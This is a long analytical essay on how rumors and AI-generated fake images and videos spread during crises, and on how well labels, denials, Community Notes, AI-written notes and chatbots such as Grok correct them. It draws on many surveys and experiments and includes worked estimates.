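In January 2025, as fires destroyed thousands of buildings around Los Angeles, AI-generated images of the Hollywood sign in flames spread online, though the sign never burned. The story was plausible because a fire did break out in the hills nearby, and it mattered to people who had seen the sign in films, but nobody needed it to decide whether to leave home. Residents had a much more urgent source of confusion on January 9, when the authorities mistakenly sent an evacuation warning meant for one area to phones all over Los Angeles County, which has about 10 million people. Shibutani would expect neighbors to start calling one another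 in that kind of situation.

After an earthquake in Venezuela in June 2026, Poynter reported that old footage, demolition videos and false claims about rescues were spreading alongside authentic images. AI tools were better than ever, but a controlled demolition already looks like a building collapsing in an earthquake, and plenty of demolition videos are online. This supports the idea that AI adds little where ordinary footage will do. False rescue claims are different because they offer good news about a particular person. They could come from a hopeful relative, or from someone who knows that people share rescue stories.

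During a heatwave in Europe the same month, posts claimed that traffic lights in Germany and Italy had melted. People nearby could check the lights themselves, so local uncertainty can't explain much of the story's appeal. Anxiety doesn't explain why AI's share of European fact-checks rose again in June, when the war's share had fallen to 1 percent. EDMO attributed the rise to a trend of AI-generated videos of World Cup fans, many of them sexualized.

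Rumors about a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship in May 2026 seem to fit the classic theory better. The disease was frightening and unfamiliar, and memories of COVID-19 were fresh. People shared a map that supposedly showed every case in the world and a false report that France had closed its schools. These claims answered questions that a worried parent might ask. But the most widespread claim was that the outbreak had been staged, and some of the people who shared it had settled on that kind of explanation in 2020.

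Most of the disaster pictures that fact-checkers examined therefore seem to fit the curiosity of people far away better than the uncertainty of people nearby. People nearby could still have been more inclined to spread rumors. Suppose an earthquake affects a million people, and 10 percent of them pass on a false claim about it. Another 300 million people see the news from far away, and 0.1 percent of them share a false picture. The people in danger are 100 times as likely to spread something false, as the theory would predict, but they account for 100,000 shares and the onlookers for 300,000. Fact-checkers will also miss most of what the people in danger tell one another in private.

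## Experiments on believing and sharing synthetic media

Experimenters can ask people how they feel and what they believe, which is rarely clear from posts and fact-checks, and can randomly assign which picture each person sees. But the experiments are less realistic, because most are online surveys in which people only say what they would share.

### Anxiety and anger

Rosnow's theory concerns anxious people, but people online are often angry instead. *The Presumed Influence of COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, a survey study, separates the two emotions by their causes. People feel anxious when they have little control over an outside threat and the situation is ambiguous. They feel angry when they blame someone for a harm. A man can be certain that the enemy bombed a hospital and furious about it. If anger makes him share the story, its spread may not depend on ambiguity.

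*Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news*, a review of psychological research, covers studies that linked anger and anxiety to falling for false stories. The link with anger fits older research, in which angry people relied more on mental shortcuts. The link with anxiety is harder to explain, because anxiety seemed to make people more willing to consider views they disagreed with. The review suggests that anxiety may matter only in combination with other emotions, beliefs and personality traits.

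*Believing and sharing misinformation, fact-checks, and accurate information on social media*, another study from the pandemic, calls anxiety a "double-edged sword" because it may weaken political bias but also make people more receptive to claims that contradict their attitudes. In a war, anxiety might make a government supporter more willing to believe reports of a defeat, whether true or false.

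*Emotions in misinformation studies* points out that researchers also need to separate the mood people are already in from their reaction to a story. Pezzo and Beckstead had already found that this difference mattered during the sniper shootings. In one newer experiment the paper cites, people who focused on their emotions became worse at telling real political headlines from false ones. In another, people shared negative articles more often. These experiments changed either how people judged a story or the story itself, and neither repeated what Walker and Beckerle did when they made students afraid of an exam. The evidence that a frightening situation makes people talk therefore still comes mainly from the older studies.

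Belief alone doesn't make people share. *Information battleground* describes an experiment in which people read negative false headlines about the EU, Russia or Tanzania. Researchers put their answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

| False stories about | Average belief | Average willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| The EU | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Russia | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Tanzania | 0.44 | 0.28 |

People believed the stories about Tanzania most and were least willing to share them. Perhaps Tanzania mattered less to them, which would fit the basic law, but the difference in sharing between Russia and Tanzania was only about a fifth of a standard deviation. The main finding was that people who perceived a conflict were more inclined to believe and share false stories about the adversary. This resembles Knapp's wartime collection, in which two thirds of the rumors expressed hostility.

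### Telling AI images from real ones

In *Deciphering authenticity in the age of AI*, Farooq and de Vreese (2025) showed 292 people in the UK ten pictures each, for ten seconds per picture. Half of the pictures were AI-generated. All of them, including those not made by AI, had been debunked by fact-checkers or were similar to pictures that had. Participants recognized 67 percent of the AI images that looked unrealistic but only 54 percent of the realistic ones, which is little better than guessing. They were also slightly less confident about the realistic ones.

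The emotional content of a picture made no significant difference. But the researchers selected pictures by asking other people whether each showed something negative or positive, so the experiment may have compared sad pictures with happy ones, not emotional pictures with neutral ones. Participants also saw the pictures out of context, and a burning tower is less upsetting if you don't know which city it is in.

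A person can answer correctly in this experiment and still be misled. Someone who says an old photo of an explosion isn't AI-generated is right, even if the caption puts the explosion in the wrong country. Skill at spotting AI therefore doesn't protect people against recycled media.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, came closer to crisis conditions. They tested 192 people, some on everyday pictures and others on sensitive subjects such as wars, disasters and political events. They also sent copies of the pictures through platforms such as WhatsApp, Telegram and X between two and six times, which compressed them and blurred details. After a first test, everyone looked at a few examples and took a second one. These are the results for the sensitive subjects:

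| Pictures | AI images called AI | Real images called AI |
|---|---|---|
| Original files, first test | 46% | 16% |
| After sharing, first test | 23% | 21% |
| Original files, second test | 59% | 20% |
| After sharing, second test | 42% | 18% |

Psychologists often measure how well people tell two things apart with the index

d′ = z(share of fakes called fake) − z(share of real items called fake)

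where z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The subtraction matters because a person who calls everything fake will catch every fake without being able to tell the difference. Such a person scores 0, as does one who guesses. The averages in the first test give a d′ of about 0.9 for the original files and 0.1 for the shared ones, so a few trips through messaging apps removed nearly all the clues. In the second test, d′ for the shared pictures rose to about 0.7. Some of that gain may come from practice, since nobody took the test twice without seeing the examples.

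Li and colleagues also asked people what they tend to do when they can't decide. In the group that saw sensitive subjects, 89 percent said they assume the picture is AI-generated. But in the first round of the test, they called only 31 percent of the original pictures and 22 percent of the shared ones AI-generated, although half of each were. People who say they no longer trust pictures may therefore still trust most of the ones they see.

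Other tests give similar or slightly better results. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues analyzed about 287,000 judgments by more than 12,500 players of an online game in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* The players were right 62 percent of the time. Training can help. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) gave 32 intelligence analysts a 30-minute course, and their accuracy rose by 9 percentage points. The course seems to have taught the analysts mainly when not to be suspicious, since most of the improvement came from real images, which they correctly identified 14.2 points more often. If half the images were real, accuracy on AI images rose by only about 4 points.

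All these scores go out of date quickly. Li and colleagues generated their sensitive pictures with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1, and companies had released several newer generators by the time Wu, Li and colleagues published their review, *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026). Some of the newer tools can keep the same people recognizable across several pictures and look up what a real place looks like. A forger could use them to produce six matching views of one explosion. Experiments that show people one picture at a time can't measure how convincing the six would be together.

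### Whether people share what they believe

*Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news* (Stefkovics and Gere, 2026) reports a survey of 27,227 people in 27 European countries, conducted in May and June 2025. Each participant read eight short news items about the war in Ukraine. Four were true and four were false, and humans had produced half of each group and AI the other half. To make the AI items, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a headline and asked it for a short text and a picture. Participants didn't know which items were which.

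| News items | Rated mostly or completely real | Willing to share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 57% | 34% |
| False | 34% | 26% |
| Human-made | 44% | 29% |
| AI-made | 47% | 31% |

Whether an item was true made much more difference than who had produced it. This agrees with an older result for video. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* reports that experiments with 5,724 Americans in 2020 found little evidence that deepfakes were especially good at fooling voters. Together, these results suggest that AI can make false stories that are roughly as convincing as those humans make, with much less effort. They support the skeptics' argument about quality but don't show what happens when there are many more such stories.

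The figures also give a rough idea of how much belief matters for sharing. Suppose that people are willing to share a fraction s₁ of the items they believe and s₀ of the items they doubt, and that true and false items differ in no other relevant way. Then

0.57 × s₁ + 0.43 × s₀ = 0.34 (true items)

0.34 × s₁ + 0.66 × s₀ = 0.26 (false items)

The solution is s₁ ≈ 0.49 and s₀ ≈ 0.14, so people would share about half of what they believed and a seventh of what they doubted. On these assumptions, the estimates fit well with prediction 3, that people pass on rumors they believe more than ones they doubt. Doubters would still account for a good part of the sharing because they outnumber believers, supplying about 9 of the 26 percentage points for false items.

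Several features of the survey could distort this estimate. Participants had to say whether they believed each item just before they said whether they would share it, which may have made them more careful than usual. The researchers used only 24 items, and the true and false ones may have differed in how interesting they were. The survey also measured only stated willingness to share, while actual sharing also depends on what the platform shows people and who will see that they shared it. Stefkovics and Gere mention an American experiment on COVID-19 in which people judged AI-made false news less accurate than human-made false news but were about equally willing to share both.

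The survey took place during the war, but most participants were far from the fighting. People in countries that border Russia or Ukraine answered much like everyone else. This is only weak evidence against the role of importance, since the war mattered to people all over Europe and none of these countries was under attack.

### Labels and detectors

If people can't recognize AI content themselves, a platform could label it. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested such labels with 4,976 people in the US and UK. People rated headlines labeled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and even when humans had written them. Participants took the label to mean that AI had done all the work, not that the headline was false.

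Labels had no such effect in an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* that messages about policy questions, such as whether colleges may pay student athletes, shifted people's views by almost 10 percentage points whether the label named AI or a human expert, even though most participants believed the labels. The two results are compatible if people can judge an argument for paying athletes without knowing who wrote it, but have to trust the source of a report that a bridge has collapsed. In that case, labels should matter more for rumors about events than for political opinions.

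People may not notice or remember where a picture came from. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 UK adults the same article with either an agency photo or a matching AI image. Some of the pictures carried a credit or label. The choice of picture barely changed demand for the outlet's newsletter, and participants were poor at recalling the picture's origin afterward.

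Farooq and de Vreese showed participants the verdict of an existing AI-image detector after each picture and let them change their answers. People did so for 34 percent of the unrealistic pictures and 41 percent of the realistic ones, and were more likely to do so when they had been less confident. The realistic AI images had fooled more people, so there were also more wrong answers to change. The researchers had picked a detector that was right about every picture in the study. A less reliable one might mislead the same unsure people, who most need help.

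Fakes can also influence people who don't believe them. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment in which deepfakes lowered viewers' opinions of the politicians they depicted. Americans who watched a video twice thought less of the politician than those who watched it once, but didn't find the video any more believable. Most of the damage had faded within a week, though a rumor in a crisis could do its harm much sooner.

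### When politicians call true reports fake

During the 2026 war with Iran, media analysts warned that AI fakes were making people distrust genuine footage, including the videos of Netanyahu, according to Arab News' *War images and video footage created by AI erode trust* (2026). Experiments can test whether people can exploit this distrust to escape blame. The "liar's dividend" is researchers' term for the benefit of dismissing real evidence as fake.

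*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, run between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read or watched a report of a real scandal in which one of four politicians had said something offensive or embarrassing. They then saw either no response or an invented one in which the politician called the report fake. The invented response either emphasized that it is hard to know what is true nowadays or blamed the politician's opponents.

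When people had read about the scandal, the first version of the lie raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations compared with silence, and the second raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, the share of people who said they would not support the politician fell from 44 percent to between 32 and 34 percent. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat more favorable. But when people had seen the scandal on video, only one of four tests found a significant effect, a gain of 0.14 standard deviations from blaming opponents in November 2022.

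The liar's dividend was largest for text, which anyone could always make up for free. It should have been largest for video if fear of deepfakes were its main source. The result suggests that as video becomes equally cheap to fake, denials may begin to cast doubt on recordings as they do on written reports. Denials worked against video only in the later round, when just 8 percent of participants had never heard of deepfakes, compared with 22 percent in the first. But that round also took place just after an election, when people may have been more partisan, and it used a different pool of participants.

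Calling a story fake news also wasn't clearly more effective than simply denying it. Schiff and colleagues compared the two directly and found a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Politicians may have got most of this benefit from ordinary denials long before generative AI.

A newer experiment found a large effect for video. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, and a claim that the politician had been drunk. Participants then read that the politician had either apologized or called the video a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.4 and 4.1 when they falsely called the video a deepfake, and both scored about 3.0 when they apologized.

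The two sets of results may not conflict, because Schiff and colleagues compared a lie about a video with silence, while Grohmann and colleagues compared it with an apology. An apology confirms the scandal, so it may have lowered the politicians' scores more than the lie raised them. Belief that someone had manipulated the video explained only about a sixth of the difference in leadership scores. Grohmann and colleagues' participants were mostly students and didn't know the politicians, and the experiment took place in early 2024, when deepfakes were more familiar than in 2021.

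Participants rated whether the video was technically manipulated on a scale from 1 (not manipulated) to 7 (manipulated), with 4 meaning "undecided". Even those who had read the politician's apology were unsure about the genuine recording, giving average ratings of 4.1 for one politician and 3.3 for the other.

### More ambiguity or less belief

When people know that fakes are cheap to make, they may become less sure what happened, in which case the basic law of rumor predicts more rumor. They may instead disbelieve whatever they see, and then they should pass on less, provided that people mostly share what they believe. Surveys can distinguish the two effects if they let people say that they aren't sure. Growing ambiguity should move answers about both true and false reports toward the middle of the scale, while general disbelief should move them all toward "false".

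*Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that tested for general disbelief among 897 Canadians in November 2023. Some watched a two-minute video about how people can use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to make political disinformation. Others watched a video about making art with the same tools, and a third group watched no video. All of them then judged whether the events in eight news items, four true and four false, had occurred.

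The disinformation video multiplied the odds of a "no" by 1.16, which would raise a 50 percent chance of "no" to about 54 percent. The increase was about the same for true and false news, and d′ hardly changed (0.12 without a video, 0.14 with the disinformation video), so people became slightly more suspicious but no better at telling true from false. Both d′ scores were low partly because the researchers had avoided items that were very easy to judge. Unlike the course that Kamali and colleagues tested, the video contained no advice on recognizing fakes.

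This result could reflect either general disbelief or uncertainty. Participants could answer only yes or no, so those who had become unsure would have chosen "no", as would those who had become convinced that the news was false. On a second measure of bias toward answering "fake", the groups didn't differ significantly.

Schiff and colleagues' last experiment is more informative because it let people say they were unsure. Among people who read no response, 44 percent believed that the politician had made the remark. Among those who read that the report was fake, 35 or 36 percent believed it, and more said they were unsure. We would expect this if ambiguity had risen, although the earlier experiments, which asked a vaguer question about belief, found no clear change. In the German experiment, the deepfake claim raised the average rating of one video from 3.3 to 4.1, almost exactly "undecided".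 The other video's rating rose from 4.1 to 5.2, past "undecided" and toward thinking the video was manipulated.

Neither team found that calling a report fake reduced trust in the media compared with silence or, in Germany, with an apology. In one of the American experiments, however, trust was lower after a claim that the report was fake than after an apology, perhaps because an apology confirms that the media were right. A specific denial therefore seems to make people less sure about a specific piece of evidence without making them distrust the media in general. Repeated exposure over several years might do more, but one-off experiments can't detect that. In Stefkovics and Gere's survey, people did not rate 43 percent of the true items as at least "mostly real", but without answers to the same questions from an earlier year, we can't say whether AI contributed.

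General disbelief has probably had only a small effect on sharing so far. Suppose that a warning like the one in Canada makes people doubt another 4 percent of what they see. If they share 49 percent of what they believe and 14 percent of what they doubt, as estimated from the European survey, their sharing falls by 4 × 0.35, or about 1.4 percentage points. This estimate is rough because it combines two experiments that used different questions in different countries. Frightened people might also pass on a doubtful warning that they would ignore in a survey.

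People also doubt the evidence against a rumor, as they did with the videos of Netanyahu. General disbelief should therefore weaken rumors that need a picture to be believable and protect those that a picture could have disproved.

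## Whether corrections still work

Early rumor researchers mostly asked whether people believe a denial. On social media it also matters whether the denial appears before most people have seen the rumor, and whether anyone has time to write one for every new fake.

### Denials and rumor control centers

DiFonzo thought denials generally work, while Shibutani thought they usually don't. Both could be right, depending on who issues the denial. *Source characteristics in denying rumors of organizational closure* (Bordia, DiFonzo and Schulz, 2000) found that a denial reduced belief and anxiety more when people considered its source honest. The source's knowledge and status made no clear difference on average, although belief fell most when the source seemed both honest and well placed to know.

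*Rumors Denials as Persuasive Messages*, by Bordia, DiFonzo and colleagues, reports three laboratory studies with a rumor about an email virus. The studies found some evidence that denials with strong arguments and a calming tone reduce belief in the rumor and anxiety. The wording and the source's credibility mattered to people who felt the topic was relevant to them. If the same is true in a war, the people in most danger will be the ones who notice that a government's denial is weak or that the government has lied before.

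In the late 1960s, at least 97 American cities opened rumor control centers to correct rumors by telephone. Residents called to ask about a rumor, and operators checked it with the police and other officials (CityLab, 2015). Detroit's call logs survive, and in the history thesis *Det(riot)ers*, Pimentel (2020) counts 1,399 calls on April 7, 1968, three days after the assassination of Martin Luther King Jr. The center averaged 17 calls a day from May to July, and by 1974 it received three to five a week. After the assassination, most callers wanted to check something specific, such as whether there were fires on 12th Street or a curfew was in force. In quieter weeks, more callers reported vague plots.

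This supports Shibutani's view that demand for news rises in a crisis. But Donovan's point that Detroit's callers mostly reported general fears held only in some weeks. The logs also don't show whether callers believed the answers, or whether rumors spread less because of them.

The centers also failed to reach many of the people with the most at stake. CityLab reports that they mainly served white callers in the suburbs, far from the unrest, while Black residents tended to ask neighbors and relatives because they didn't trust the authorities. In Los Angeles, two Black activists founded an independent center in 1968 and sent volunteers to the scene to find out what had happened. Celes King III considered the center very effective, but as one of its founders he was not a neutral judge.

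Public relations professionals gave DiFonzo and Bordia a similar impression. According to Holmes (2002), hotlines and denials by a credible third party generally worked, but few organizations used them. Some of the professionals also described rumors that died out even though everyone had ignored them. So a rumor that fades after a denial might have faded without one, as rumors do in the mathematical models. To find out, researchers need to compare people who saw the denial with similar people who didn't.

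### Belief, sharing and what remains after a correction

Experiments provide that comparison. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites meta-analyses, which combine many experiments, and studies in several countries in which corrections reduced belief in false claims. One of the meta-analyses, by Nathan Walter and colleagues in 2020, covered 30 studies of political misinformation and found that a fact-check had an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations. If half of a group would otherwise believe a claim, and belief follows a bell curve, a shift of that size leaves about 39 percent believing it. A false report about a bridge may be easier to correct, because fewer people have a political reason to defend it.

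The evidence on sharing comes largely from studies of warning labels. In 2024, Cameron Martel and David Rand pooled 21 experiments in which people saw false headlines with or without a label. The labels reduced belief in the headlines by about 28 percent and willingness to share them by about 25 percent.

Labels reduce sharing more than one would expect if they worked only by changing what people believe. If half of people believe a headline at first, a 28 percent reduction in belief leaves 36 percent who believe it. The European survey described earlier implied that people share about 49 percent of what they believe and 14 percent of what they doubt. At those rates, sharing would fall from about 32 to 27 percent, a reduction of roughly 16 percent, compared with the 25 percent observed. This comparison is rough because it combines different studies. People probably also hold back because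 they don't want to be seen sharing something with a warning on it. If so, a refutation can reduce circulation even among people who still believe the rumor.

People can also accept a correction but continue to reason from the false claim. In a 1994 experiment, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said that a closet had held cans of oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many people remembered the correction but still mentioned the paint or gas when they explained details of the fire, such as the thick smoke. They did so less often if the correction came with another explanation, such as signs of arson.

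People often keep relying on a false claim after it has been corrected, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. One explanation is that people build a causal story, and a retraction that offers no other cause leaves a gap in it. If they are told that paint didn't cause the smoke in a fire, but not what did, they go back to blaming the paint. Another explanation is that people recall the false detail more easily than its retraction. Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined 32 studies of the effect in 2020 and found that corrections, on average, removed most but not all of the false claim's influence. Corrections worked less well when people had already encountered the claim several times.

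A correction can show that crisis media is false without establishing what happened. Someone who learns that a video of a burning airbase came from a video game still doesn't know whether a missile hit the base. Under the basic law of rumor, that question may be as ambiguous as it was before the video appeared.

### Why results on Community Notes seem to conflict

Community Notes let researchers study correction outside the laboratory. X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful, so readers don't have to trust a single source, such as a government or a newspaper.

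Chrysidis and colleagues mention a randomized test that X ran during the Community Notes pilot, in which users who saw notes were 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or repost misleading posts. In *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2023) found no significant reduction in reposts or likes after notes became visible to all US users in October 2022 and to the rest of the world in December. They think notes probably appeared too late, after posts had passed their fastest spread.

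In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) showed how both results could be true. They tracked 40,078 posts for which someone had proposed a note between March and June 2023, and 6,757 of these eventually displayed one. For each post that did, they built a comparison from posts without a visible note that had gained reposts, likes, replies and views at a similar pace until the note appeared.

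| | Change after the note appeared | Change in the post's total |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

The two columns differ because a note can't undo what has already happened:

reduction in the total = reduction after the note × share still to come

For reposts, 11.6 divided by 46.1 is about 0.25, so three quarters of the reposts had taken place before the note appeared. The same calculation shows how much speed matters:

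| Time from post to visible note | Reposts still to come | Reduction in those | Reduction in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours | 50% | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12 to 23 hours | 28% | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23 to 47 hours | 11% | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | 2% | 6.2% | 0.1% |

Notes in the last row may even have drawn attention to old posts, which got 14 percent more new views and 27 percent more new replies than the posts they were compared with.

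Most posts with a proposed note never displayed one, which dilutes the effect further. If the 17 percent that did were no more popular than the others, notes reduced reposts across the whole collection by only about 2 percent (0.17 × 11.6). A study of the roll-out could easily miss a difference that small. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chuai and colleagues later measured the spread of posts that had received a note and found an average reduction of 62 percent.

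Total reposts can fall by more than each user's likelihood of reposting, because a person who doesn't repost something also prevents the reposts that would have followed. This may help explain why reposts fell by 46 percent when individual users in the pilot became only 25 to 34 percent less likely to repost. If each repost leads to another 0.5 on average, as in the earlier example of retweets, one repost produces 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) = 1 more in the end. If notes reduce the rate by 30 percent, to 0.35, it produces 0.35 / (1 − 0.35), or 0.54, which is 46 percent fewer. The exact match is a coincidence, because the 0.5 is invented, but Slaughter and colleagues found that chains of reposts became shorter after a note appeared, even allowing for the smaller number of reposts.

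Notes also seem to work better on posts with images or video than on posts with only text. New reposts fell by 51 percent for posts with one image, 46 percent for posts with one video, and 38 percent for posts with only text. Notes about altered media had some of the largest effects. These are correlations, and the data come from 2023, when few of the altered pictures were AI-generated.

### How long AI fakes wait for a note

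In the data collected by Chrysidis and colleagues, AI videos took longer to receive a first proposed note than miscaptioned videos did, with a median of 11.3 hours after posting compared with 9.1 hours. Once someone had written a note, however, raters reached agreement more often on AI videos (36.2 percent) than on miscaptioned ones (29.5 percent).

Agreement here includes agreement that a note is unhelpful. Notes on AI videos were also rated helpful more often, at 81 percent compared with 71 percent for miscaptioned videos. Multiplying these shares by the agreement rates suggests that about 29 in 100 AI videos and 21 in 100 miscaptioned videos got a helpful note, though this estimate is rough because one figure counts posts and the other counts notes. For images, the difference in agreement was much smaller, at 30.5 versus 28.4 percent.

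Chrysidis and colleagues suggest that AI fakes still contain visible mistakes, and that note-writers can cite detection tools as evidence. A soldier with three hands looks wrong to people of any party, but political opponents may argue over where a real explosion was filmed. However, a convincing AI video that nobody recognizes gets no note identifying it as AI, so these figures don't count it as an AI fake. Agreement may be high partly because users mainly notice the easy cases.

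The delay matters more than the agreement. After 11.3 hours, half of the AI videos still had no proposed note, let alone a visible one. By then, these videos had missed most of the period in which, in 2023, a note could reduce total reposts by a quarter.

During the 2026 war with Iran, a fake video of Dubai's Burj Khalifa collapsing had more than 12 million views by the time a crowdsourced system had debunked it, according to Arab News. Suppose it would have gained another 12 million without a note. Notes reduce later views by 13.5 percent on average, so a note would have prevented about 1.6 million of the 24 million. It would have done more good than that, because many of the later viewers would have read it, but it couldn't have helped anyone who watched the video earlier and never saw it again.

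This claim was at least easy to settle, because the tower was still standing the next day. A fake strike on a closed military base could do more harm even with far fewer views.

### One note for every fake

The Burj Khalifa video was a single fake, but software can make a hundred versions of a scene almost as cheaply as one. Slaughter and colleagues report that X now automatically attaches an existing note to other posts with the same image. This works well for recycled media, because one note can cover a hundred posts of the same old picture of an explosion. But if accounts post a hundred newly generated pictures, each may need its own note.

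Readers also have to rate each note. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, say a note effectively needs at least ten ratings before X can display it. Displaying notes on all hundred generated pictures therefore takes at least 1,000 ratings, compared with at least ten for the recycled one. Of the notes still without a verdict, 54 percent had fewer than ten ratings.

The supply of ratings depends on volunteers. Brookings points out that a company can move its own moderators to a crisis but can't control which volunteers turn up. It counted more than 5,000 notes that mentioned AI in the opening weeks of the 2026 war. Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025) found in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* that many note-writers leave and that only about 10 percent of notes earned a helpful rating, a share that was falling. *Consensus Stability of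 Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30 percent of the notes X had displayed later disappeared, though less often on posts with pictures or video.

After a misleading post receives a note, the odds that its author deletes it roughly double, but corrected users don't detectably reduce their misleading posting afterward (*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, 2026). Small accounts often gain followers after receiving a note, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025). Being corrected may not hurt people who make money from views unless X also stops paying them.

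### Notes written by AI

If AI makes fakes easier to produce, it can do the same for corrections. Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI programs that propose notes, while human raters still decide which ones appear. Miller and colleagues report that the daily number of helpful notes has since risen by 86 percent. In June 2026, X's own program, the Community Writer, produced 52 percent of helpful notes while using only 22 percent of ratings, partly because it deletes notes that seem likely to fail based on early ratings. For 42 percent of posts with a helpful note, only AI programs had proposed notes.

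The researchers describe AI notes as an addition to human ones, which seems mostly right. Suppose there were 100 helpful notes a day before the change and 186 after it. If the Community Writer wrote 52 percent of the 186, or 97, everyone else wrote 89. So notes from other writers may have fallen by about a tenth, though the 52 percent and the 86 percent come from different months. The 86 percent increase is also a before-and-after comparison, and other changes at X could have contributed to it.

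Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, independently tested AI-written notes on X. From November 2025 to January 2026, their program wrote 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. Raters on the left, right and center all rated the AI notes more favorably on average, and tended to consider them more neutral and better sourced. But X displayed 13 percent of the AI notes and 18 percent of the human ones.

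Timing explains at least part of this difference. AI programs could then see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so when a post had both kinds of note, the human one usually came first. The median AI note got 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the median human note, and X's formula gives lower scores to notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher.

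The AI notes, however, had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, which is the most important result for false crisis media. They did best on subjects such as health, where a program can look up an established answer. No authority has yet published an answer about a newly generated video.

### Correcting the claim or the picture

Correcting a claim doesn't take more work as the number of fakes grows. If a hundred fake videos show the Burj Khalifa collapsing, evidence that the tower is still standing refutes all of them and any made later, while evidence that one video is AI-generated discredits only that video.

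People also seem to ask about claims more than pictures. Wack and Warren studied requests from January and February 2026 in which X users asked Grok, the platform's chatbot, to check posts. Almost 90 percent of the requests that Grok answered were about whether a claim was factual, and only 5 percent were about whether an image or video was authentic. However, the requests covered every kind of topic, and someone who asks "is this true?" under a video may be asking about both the claim and the video.

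How far notes on individual pictures can go depends on what readers conclude from them. Suppose that a person sees five fake videos of the same event, and each has a 20 percent chance of carrying a note. The chance of seeing at least one note is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67

If one note is enough to make people doubt the event, notes on a fifth of the videos can reach two thirds of viewers. If each note makes people doubt only the video it is attached to, they still see four out of five fakes uncorrected. They may even trust those fakes more, since Wack and Warren cite an experiment in which labels on some false headlines made unlabeled ones seem more accurate.

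Correcting the claim is hard because somebody has to know what happened. An investigator can prove that a clip of a burning airbase is old without knowing anything about the base. But somebody has to see the base to say that it is undamaged, and few people outside the military could do so after satellite companies withheld their images of the Gulf in 2026. Those who could were mostly parties to the war. Roosevelt had the same problem after Pearl Harbor, when he had the facts but many Americans suspected him.

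The kind of rumor may also matter. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) describes an experiment in which both notes and links to related news articles reduced belief in misleading posts. Notes worked better against rumors of good news, and articles against rumors of bad news. Perhaps frightened people need to know what is happening, which they can learn from an article, and not just that one post is wrong. That would fit the warehouse experiment, in which people stopped relying on the paint and gas more readily when they had another explanation.

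### Chatbots as fact-checkers

A chatbot can respond to a claim far sooner than a volunteer can write a note. Grok typically answers within seconds, according to Wack and Warren. Of the 29,294 posts in their data that users had asked Grok to check, 84.4 percent never received a note of any kind, and only 3.3 percent displayed one. *Asking Grok* (2026) also found little overlap between the posts people ask Grok about and those with notes. But a reply from Grok often reaches only a small audience, while everyone who sees a post can read a note displayed on it.

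Chatbots do reasonably well on ordinary claims. Wack and Warren cite a comparison on 188 posts in which Grok 3 agreed with professional fact-checkers 57.9 percent of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another only 59.3 percent of the time. These figures suggest that Grok was about as consistent with the professionals as they were with one another, but they don't measure how often it was right.

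Chatbots have a worse record in wars. In June 2025, an AI-generated video of a bombed airport received almost 7 million views on X, and hundreds of users asked Grok whether it was real. Researchers at the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab tabulated more than 300 of its answers. Some said that the video probably showed real damage and others that it was probably not authentic, sometimes within minutes of each other, according to Michigan Public's *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts* (2025). Grok still contradicted itself when it could refer to a Community Note, but it was more consistent, so it depended partly on the slower system it might otherwise replace.

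Two people who asked Grok about the airport could get opposite answers, each from what seemed to be a neutral authority. For them, the correction may have added to the ambiguity, as other conflicting reports do.

In March 2026, Grok also mislabeled real evidence. Its answers described footage of the devastated school in Minab as an attack in Pakistan or Afghanistan, and images of a 2024 missile strike in Lebanon as a traditional festival in Spain, EDMO reports. According to Brookings, it also labeled genuine videos of Netanyahu as deepfakes, which encouraged the rumors about him. These errors came nine months after the airport video, so the problem persisted in newer models. But they are individual cases that fact-checkers noticed, and nobody has published an error rate for Grok's answers about the war.

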